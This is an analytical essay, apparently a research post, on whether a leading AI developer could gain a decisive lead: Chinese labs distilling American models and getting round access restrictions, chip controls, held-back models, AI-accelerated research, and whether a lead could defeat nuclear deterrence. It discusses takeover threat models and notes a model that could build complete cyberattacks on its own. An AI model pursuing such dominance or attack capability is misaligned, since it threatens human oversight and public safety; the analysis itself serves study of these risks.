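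OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, the White House made a similar accusation against "foreign entities", mainly Chinese ones.

In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint warning, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

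The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers than those from February. The numbers cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily rates.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
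| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. If they forwarded requests from someone testing their models, the scores would partly reflect Claude's performance. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's test of V4 Pro, avoid that problem.

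China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and said the country's AI came from scientific and technological self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier suspicion in its R1 paper by showing that reinforcement learning also improved an Alibaba model older than o1-preview, but that experiment doesn't establish what DeepSeek did in 2026.

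Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation look important, but the accusations also come from OpenAI and the agencies. Outside researchers also found evidence that Moonshot and Z.ai may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

### How much distillation helps

Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that R1's worked examples contained 6.4 billion. A third of the collected tokens would be about 8 to 21 times as many, though CNAS says that a third would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude". The three companies' shares were also far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples.

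Alibaba's campaign was about a thousand times as large. If its exchanges were equally long, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba pretrained its 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, so the campaign's data would be a substantial amount even for a leading developer.

These volumes don't show how much better the students became. Measuring that directly would require training a leading Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the models and the data. Benchmark scores don't show this either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software and science than on abstract puzzles, but that may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers care more about them.

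CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise put so much effort into it. Their effort is good evidence that distillation saves them money, but weaker evidence that they couldn't keep up without it.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) doubts that Chinese labs need distillation. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models. He says distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point before reinforcement learning, which brings the big improvements. He thinks Chinese labs could hire experts at home to write comparable data, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier.

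Beren's argument is convincing for maths and programming problems with checkable answers, where R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples. It is weaker for tasks where a capable judge has to assess the answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, so the teacher model can contribute to this later stage of training too.

scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing of China's progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, even though the American labs have more compute and better models. Distillation could explain this, but so could training towards the kinds of tasks in the index. He also picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, so they may just have been lucky.

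Other analysts give more credit to the followers' own engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found a much more efficient form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to all the others. Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, and Burke says the Chinese methods simplify the calculations by a factor of about ten. He thinks a chip shortage pushed Chinese labs to look for more efficient methods while American labs used more compute.

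The two explanations are compatible. Distillation also saves followers scarce chips, because the teacher model runs on American hardware. It has probably saved them months of work on particular skills, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of their progress.

### The cuts of autumn 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. At the time, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The controls didn't stop that lead from shrinking to months, partly because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries.

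A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also made their models harder to distil.

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described the consequences for Z.ai and Moonshot, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) added details from a Reuters report. Only two of the consequences had already happened.

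| Consequence | Status |
|---|---|
| Z.ai is behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation | Reported effect |
| The same kind of safeguards have slowed Moonshot's work | Reported effect |
| The chip rule delays GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later | Forecast |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases grows from six months to a year or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing |
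| Moonshot's Kimi K4 arrives around mid-2027 | Forecast, on the same condition |

The reported effects are small so far. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, so it was only weeks late. Only one source blamed the delay on the safeguards. The chip rule was too new to have had much effect on any finished model. The claim in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months is also a forecast.

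Even if Moonshot's release interval did double from six months to 12, its average lag would grow by three months rather than double, as long as each new model still arrived as close to the frontier as before. A follower's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is longer than its release-day lag by half the release interval, which is three months with releases every six months and six months with releases every 12. China's lag as a whole would grow less if other Chinese labs released good models in between.

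The companies are also looking for ways around the cuts. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers are also switching to Gemini. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips. In November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs like one with two to three trillion.

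### Models that leaders hold back

Lags based on release dates leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. OpenAI finished GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic matched it 11.6 months after that release with Claude 3 Opus. If Anthropic finished Opus two months before releasing it, the lag between the finished models was almost 17 months. The error is the difference between the two delays, so release dates give the right lag if both companies wait equally long. scaling01 thinks American labs' more thorough safety testing may add about a month to the Chinese lag.

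Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it in April and gave access only to selected organisations. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, three and a half months after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scores almost the same as Mythos Preview on the ECI, and scaling01 believes it is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

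scaling01's forecast in July was that Chinese labs would need roughly 9 to 11 months from the April announcement to match Mythos Preview on the ECI. The short end, in late December 2026, came from Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends, and the long end, in March 2027, from the trend for the best Chinese models.

Those dates were still ahead in early December, but later results suggest that the forecast was slightly too long, at least for some skills:

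- Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 1.8 points higher than scaling01 had assumed. At Moonshot's rate of progress, that is worth about seven weeks, although comparing different editions of the index is rough.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been the first to do. Other tests still put GLM-5.3 well behind the leading models.
- In October, six and a half months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on the Artificial Analysis index.

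None of these results shows that a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview in general, because they come largely from the kinds of tasks that followers do best. The delays reported in November are also evidence against a general match. If Chinese labs don't reach Mythos Preview's level until Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027, catching up will have taken them over 14 months.

scaling01 also guessed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models, and that nobody would talk of China catching up if they released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. He was only partly right. Fable 5.1 scored about nine points above K3 on the ECI, but both it and GPT-6 Astra were behind K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

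### How much secrecy would lengthen the lag

Holding back a model lengthens the true lag only if followers need access to it. Each month of delay sets followers back a month if they rely entirely on copying the model's answers, but doesn't slow them if they make all their progress independently.

The history of GLM-5.3 suggests that followers don't need access to the best model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. It also says that Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview on some cybersecurity tasks about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. One company's restrictions do little to slow followers while a competitor sells a model that is nearly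 as useful.

If every leader kept its best models and methods private, followers would lose more. They would have only older models to distil, and they might not know what the leaders' new models could do. A secret that lasts a year could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, even if, as Cloutier and colleagues write, "nothing stays secret forever".

The lag formula from the discussion of compute costs gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability tenfold each year. Secrecy might leave the follower with only half of those gains on a log scale, so the compute it needs would fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The table gives the lag in months.

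| | Follower's compute grows fourfold a year | Follower's compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Follower gets all the gains | 7.5 | 12 |
| Follower gets half the gains | 11 | 24 |

In this example, secrecy alone adds three and a half months, and a freeze on the follower's compute adds four and a half. Together they more than triple the lag. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible if the chip controls hold and the leaders stop their methods from spreading. But the controls would have to work much better than they have since 2022, and a complete freeze is unlikely while China makes its own chips.

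Secrecy would also make the lag harder to see. If leaders kept their best models for internal use, a follower could reach the top of every public ranking while the real gap grew.

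## Whether leads stay short once AI speeds up AI research

Nearly all the lags measured so far come from years when people did most of the research that improved AI. Premise 3 assumes that leads will stay about as short once AI does much of that work. Even if they do, each month may bring far more progress, so a follower the same number of months behind could be much further behind in capability.

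### Six months at a faster pace

Suppose AI becomes good enough at some threshold to speed up its developer's research by a factor of m. The follower reaches the threshold L months after the leader and works at the old pace until then. When it gets there, the leader has already spent L months working m times as fast:

leader's distance past the threshold = L × m months of old-pace progress

The table uses a six-month lag. The last column converts progress into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

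| Leader's speed-up | Months of old-pace progress | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| 2 times | 12 | 14 |
| 5 times | 30 | 35 |
| 20 times | 120 | 140 |

GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.1 came out more than three years apart and differ by about 40 points. With a fivefold speed-up, a six-month lead would be a gap of nearly 40 points. The last row is only arithmetic, since nobody knows what a score 140 points above today's models would mean.

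In every row, the follower stays six months behind in calendar time, as in Bostrom's example, because it also speeds up once it crosses the threshold.

### What would narrow the gap

The follower might speed up before it reaches the threshold, by renting the leader's AI or downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good. If it works at f times the old pace, it needs only L / f months to get there, and the leader's distance past the threshold falls to L × m / f. For a six-month lag, that gives these gaps in months of old-pace progress:

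| Leader's speed-up | Follower at the old pace | Follower twice as fast | Follower as fast as the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 times | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 times | 120 | 60 | 6 |

In the last column, the capability gap is the same as before anyone sped up, but the time lag is shorter. Progress that took six months at the old pace takes about five weeks at five times the pace and nine days at 20 times.

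Assuming that AI starts to speed up research only at a sharp threshold also exaggerates the gap. AI's help with research has grown gradually, so a follower whose models are six months behind gets roughly the help that the leader got six months ago. Suppose the leader now works at twice its old pace and the follower at 1.5 times that pace. By the time the follower reaches the leader's current level, the leader will be ahead by about eight months of progress at the old pace. It would be ahead by 12 if the follower had no speedup.

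Leaks could also limit the gap. Suppose the follower learns of each discovery two months after the leader makes it, and can use it immediately. That two-month delay equals ten months of progress at the old pace if the leader's research becomes five times as fast, and 40 months if it becomes 20 times as fast. Leaks would have to speed up as much as research does to keep the gap at its old size.

Finally, progress might hit a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is five years of progress past the threshold, measured at the old pace. A leader working 20 times as fast gets there in three months. A follower six months behind crosses the threshold in month six, speeds up by the same factor, and reaches the ceiling in month nine. The ceiling guarantees that the follower catches up, but the leader is about five years ahead from month three to month six.

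A ceiling on software might not stop progress altogether, because AI could also improve chip technology and chip production. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that involved the whole chain of chip production would spread it across many countries and industries.

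### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a lead of months could be enough if the takeoff ran at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, because one nation had several times been strong enough to conquer the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. The weak point in his argument turned out to be how much the follower speeds up along with the leader.

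Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead even though all the others together make more discoveries. In the model, each project decides whether to publish its innovations or hoard them. Every project can use published innovations, but only the discoverer can use hoarded ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with and stays ahead.

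He imagined the leading AI companies becoming more secretive early in takeoff. They could live on money from investors, parent companies or governments for a few years, as DeepMind had done while losing large sums. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because companies would still consist of ordinary people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

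In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his range of speed-ups gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal the 30 years he considered sufficient only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. As an invented example, suppose the leader has 100 ideas the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. Later, shared discoveries help everyone work ten times as fast, and the leader has 200 ideas the follower lacks. The follower now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so the leader is only about ten weeks ahead.

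He compares the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows slightly and the time gap shrinks a great deal.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century. He now saw "a strong automatic force" against a decisive strategic advantage, and this force grows stronger the more widely takeoff is spread among projects. But he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain such an advantage.

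A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said his model was rough. The two leads can move in opposite directions. In the example above, the leader's stock of secret ideas doubles while its lead in time falls by four-fifths. If 200 secret ideas are enough to make better weapons than anyone else's, the shorter lead in time is less reassuring than his correction suggests.

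His correction applies fully only if most progress is public, and private methods already seem to contribute about as much to efficiency as shared ones. Companies that sell AI that is good at research speed up their rivals too, but if they keep it to themselves, more of the acceleration happens inside one company, and the leader benefits from its own faster progress as well as from public advances.

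### How large the speed-up could become

The speed-up might grow much larger once AI can do all of the research. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a median guess of five years of normal progress in the first year after a company fully automates AI research. That is equivalent to a millionfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods). Research counts as fully automated here if removing all but five or ten of the people would slow progress by less than 5%.

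If AI progress held steady at five times its normal pace, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of normal progress, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, that increase would improve AI's research ability by slightly more than the difference between an AI company's median employee and its best few researchers. The leader could also run about 30 times as many copies of its AI at twice the speed.

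Redwood Research guesses that a company that has just automated its research could run AI equivalent to a million human researchers, each nearly as good as the best. With the same chips, a leader six months past that point would have the equivalent of about 60 million researchers, and they would be more capable. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative, since it depends on a series of guesses, including how human exam results translate into research ability.

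In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought considered progress from better software alone, with no extra chips. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. If the pace were steady, a six-month lead would equal more than 18 months of progress in the first case and more than five years in the second.

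Their model depends on how much AI speeds up research at the start, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. Nobody has good data on any of these. A radically new method might also produce abilities that no amount of compute could have achieved before, and then measuring progress in years of research at the old pace would mean little.

The main objection is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

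speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

On this formula, ten times as much research labour with the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. A 20-fold speed-up would require AI to increase research labour more than 200-fold.

The formula also suggests that chips could matter more to leads once AI does the research. Suppose a follower copies nothing from the leader and has as many researchers but only a tenth of the chips for experiments. It makes progress about 35% as fast. If AI does the research and the follower can also run only a tenth as many copies of the AI, it makes progress a tenth as fast. While people do the research, a country short of chips can partly make up for it by training and hiring good researchers, but AI researchers need chips too.

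*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, combines a fast takeoff with a short lead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that companies in the scenario automate AI research in 2027, which causes an intelligence explosion. A Chinese developer, helped by stolen model weights, is about two months behind the leading American company when that company's overseers must decide whether to slow down. Fear of losing that lead is one of the main reasons to keep going. If research were moving at 20 times its old pace, two months would bring as much progress as more than three years did before.

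Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers the objection about chips by noting that smarter researchers use them more efficiently. About half of AI's recent scaling has come from better methods, so if methods improved ten times as fast with no new chips, overall progress would be five times as fast. But this calculation assumes that methods would improve ten times as fast, which is the point in dispute.

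### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The best evidence so far of a speed-up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

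METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Way of measuring | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

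METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

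Even if AI agents could do half of a company's research tasks unaided, research might not go twice as fast, because people would have to check the agents' results and the tasks that agents can't do may take the longest.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

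Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Both extrapolations assume AI caused the speed-up and will cause more of it.

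In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

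Other evidence makes this plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, followers can get the same one-time improvement later, and Anthropic's faster progress isn't evidence that it will keep pulling ahead.

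Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up progress but thinks METR overstates its contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute also speeds up progress. Counting the effect of that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. On this account, a follower with equally good AI could still fall behind if it couldn't buy the extra chips.

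The evidence that progress has roughly doubled in speed is fairly good, but the cause is much less certain. If a follower six months behind hadn't sped up at all, the gap would equal 12 months of progress at the old pace. No one has made a comparable study of a Chinese lab, but those labs have strong coding models of their own, so they have probably sped up somewhat.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. This fits Kokotajlo's prediction that leading companies would become more secretive. But Anthropic still sells its models, so its rivals can use Claude to speed up their work even if they can't read the research behind it.

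### How much the record can tell us

Many people who expect one project to break away also expect short leads until it does. In *AI 2027*, the race is close while people do most of the research, and the lead stays short afterwards when measured in months. A record of short leads before 2027 is therefore roughly what the scenario predicts.

The close-race view is that competitors stay near each other in capability throughout takeoff, and the breakaway view is that the leader pulls away once AI does most of the research. A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation favours one view over the other. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

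Suppose followers had a 90% chance of matching leaders within months from 2023 to 2026 if the close-race view is right, and a 70% chance if the breakaway view is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so the record supports the close-race view only slightly. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the close-race view a 56% chance.

The record is stronger evidence against the view that a breakaway would come earlier. If someone thought one project would probably leave the others behind by 2026, and gave the record we have only a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability of the close-race view rises from 50% to 82%. Sacks was right about this version when he said the "Doomer narratives" had failed, but wrong if he meant every theory in which one project ends up far ahead.

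We also can't treat each new match as independent evidence. If we did, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 per match would compound to more than 10 after ten matches, and the probability of the close-race view would rise above 90%. But the matches have common causes, such as falling compute costs, open research and access to the leaders' models. Once we know those conditions held in 2024, we should expect many matches that year on either view. Ten matches under those conditions are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the conditions change.

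Better evidence would come from a time when AI had made the leader's research much faster, perhaps five times the old pace. If followers had sped up equally and stayed as close in capability, a six-month lag would shrink to about five weeks. A lag that stayed at six months would mean the gap in capability had grown fivefold, so even a steady lag during takeoff would be evidence against the close-race view.

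Suppose there were a 60% chance under the close-race view that lags would shrink roughly in proportion to the speed-up, and a 10% chance under the breakaway view. Seeing them shrink that much would raise the probability of the close-race view from 56% to 89%. Seeing them shrink much less, stay the same or grow would lower it to 36%. One such observation would be stronger evidence than the whole record from 2023 to 2026.

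To tell whether leads stay short as AI speeds up AI research, we'd need to know when leaders first had each model internally, since they might not release their best ones. We'd also need to compare the models on tests that followers couldn't train for. The recent lags are too uncertain to answer the question. Chinese developers took eight or nine months to match the best models of spring and summer 2025, but only about five to match GPT-5.3 Codex. We'd expect the lag to shrink like this if followers had sped up too, but a single release can shift it by as much.

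Waiting for clearer evidence also becomes riskier as research speeds up. At 20 times the old pace, if an observer took three months to confirm that the leader was pulling away, the finding would be out of date by what used to be five years of progress.

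## Whether a lead of months could be turned into dominance

If AI speeds up research so much that a lead of a few months means a large gap in capability, one side will briefly have much better AI than anyone else. According to premise 4, that period is too short to gain dominance. The strongest historical counterexample to the idea that a lead brings control is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted over four years but didn't let the United States dominate the world.

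### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The first American test took place on 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For most of the 49 months in between, the United States had very few bombs. These are the totals that Gartner gives in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*:

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1946 | 11 |
| 1947 | 32 |
| 1948 | 110 |
| 1949 | 235 |

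Other counts are lower. The history blog Weapons and Warfare estimates 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in late 1948. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled.

Just over a month after Hiroshima, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Mass production of a standard bomb began only in March 1949. By Gartner's figures, they got the minimum that year and the ideal number in 1951, after the monopoly had ended.

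The early bombs yielded about 20 kilotons, roughly the same as the Nagasaki bomb, and they were hard to deliver. According to Weapons and Warfare, crews would have needed five to six days to leave their base in New Mexico, collect the bombs and reach a forward base. By the time they crossed the Atlantic, a war in Europe might have been over. In late 1948 the air force had 60 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and they would have flown without fighter escorts.

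There was little political will to use the monopoly either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that American leaders doubted the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A few people did want to use the advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who called for preventive strikes (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

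Few Americans could judge how much advantage the atomic monopoly gave their country. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained in 1949 that only a handful of people knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

The small American stockpile can't fully explain why the United States didn't turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance. The Soviet Union still had to build an arsenal after its first test, so American superiority outlasted the monopoly. But bombing Soviet cities wouldn't have let the United States govern the country.

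### Where the comparison fails

Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can speed up its own improvement, along with later steps such as designing weapons and running factories. A company can also start thousands of copies of a finished model as soon as it has the chips, whereas the United States took about three years to go from six atomic bombs to a hundred.

A month's lead in AI could therefore matter much more than a month's lead in bombs. If AI made everything happen 20 times as fast, 49 months of progress would take about two and a half months. But mining, construction and crew training would have to speed up that much, as well as research.

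Another difference favours the follower. If the United States or China gained a large lead in AI today, it would face rivals that could answer a nuclear attack with one of their own, which no country could have done to the United States in 1945.

### From a better model to power

A lead in AI can become a lead in power even if the follower matches the leader's model before the leader has finished putting it to use. If both sides need two years to get from a model to a new weapon, a leader that has the model six months earlier will also have the weapon six months earlier. But the length of that process matters too, because two years gives the follower plenty of time to find out what is coming and prepare for it.

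To turn its lead into dominance, the leader first needs enough chips. Chips that are serving paying customers or designing weapons can't improve the AI at the same time, so the more chips the leader uses to exploit its lead, the fewer it has to extend it.

Governments then have to put the AI to use. Winter-Levy says they rarely adopt a technology as fast as engineers invent it, because they have to test it, rewrite military doctrine and change how their bureaucracies operate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that using AI on a secret project could reduce vetting, because a government has to vet every engineer but would have to clear an AI system only once.

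Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to use a lead, since they need no factories. But Winter-Levy notes that nuclear command networks are among the best protected anywhere, and that an attacker who stays inside one for long risks discovery. Attackers also cannot safely test their software on the real target, because the test could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

New weapons need factories. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by doing the intellectual work. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration, and 31 to 51% on making and launching their products.

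If AI did all the research and administration for free, these companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require the cost of making and launching things to drop by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale thinks it could drop that much, because intellectual work also makes up much of the price of components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

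### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country that got through all these steps would still have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that even a large lead in AI probably wouldn't overcome a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. When both sides have this capability, neither can attack without risking its own destruction, a situation called mutual assured destruction.

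A country with a second-strike capability can resist a much richer rival on the issues it cares about most. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to make it do what they want.

There are three ways to take this capability away, and each is very hard:

- **Destroy every weapon at once.** Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is almost useless, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.
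- **Stop the order to fire.** Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.
- **Shoot down the missiles.** The defender has less than 30 minutes, and decoys are cheap. The United States has discussed spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

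A simple calculation shows how reliable the first method would have to be. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one:

chance that none survives = p^100

If p is 99%, the chance of complete success is only 37%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a p of 99.9%. The chances wouldn't be independent, since one good decoy could hide many launchers. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack to find out how likely it was to succeed.

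Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that defenders can respond with simple measures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. A country might therefore keep its deterrent even if its AI were years behind.

Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile even if it didn't fully succeed. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing view in the US government that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic specialists reply that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be unbearable. AI that found most of a rival's weapons might make American threats more believable if the strategists are right, but would change little if the specialists are.

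Pimpale is less confident that deterrence will last. He argues that the obstacles to defeating it are mostly financial, and that a large AI lead could overcome them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike.

His main argument is about how much each side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender wins easily.

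But a drop from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold drop. That would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. A richer country could still win at those prices, but it would take years of visible construction.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". They think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, the leader has a window in which to act:

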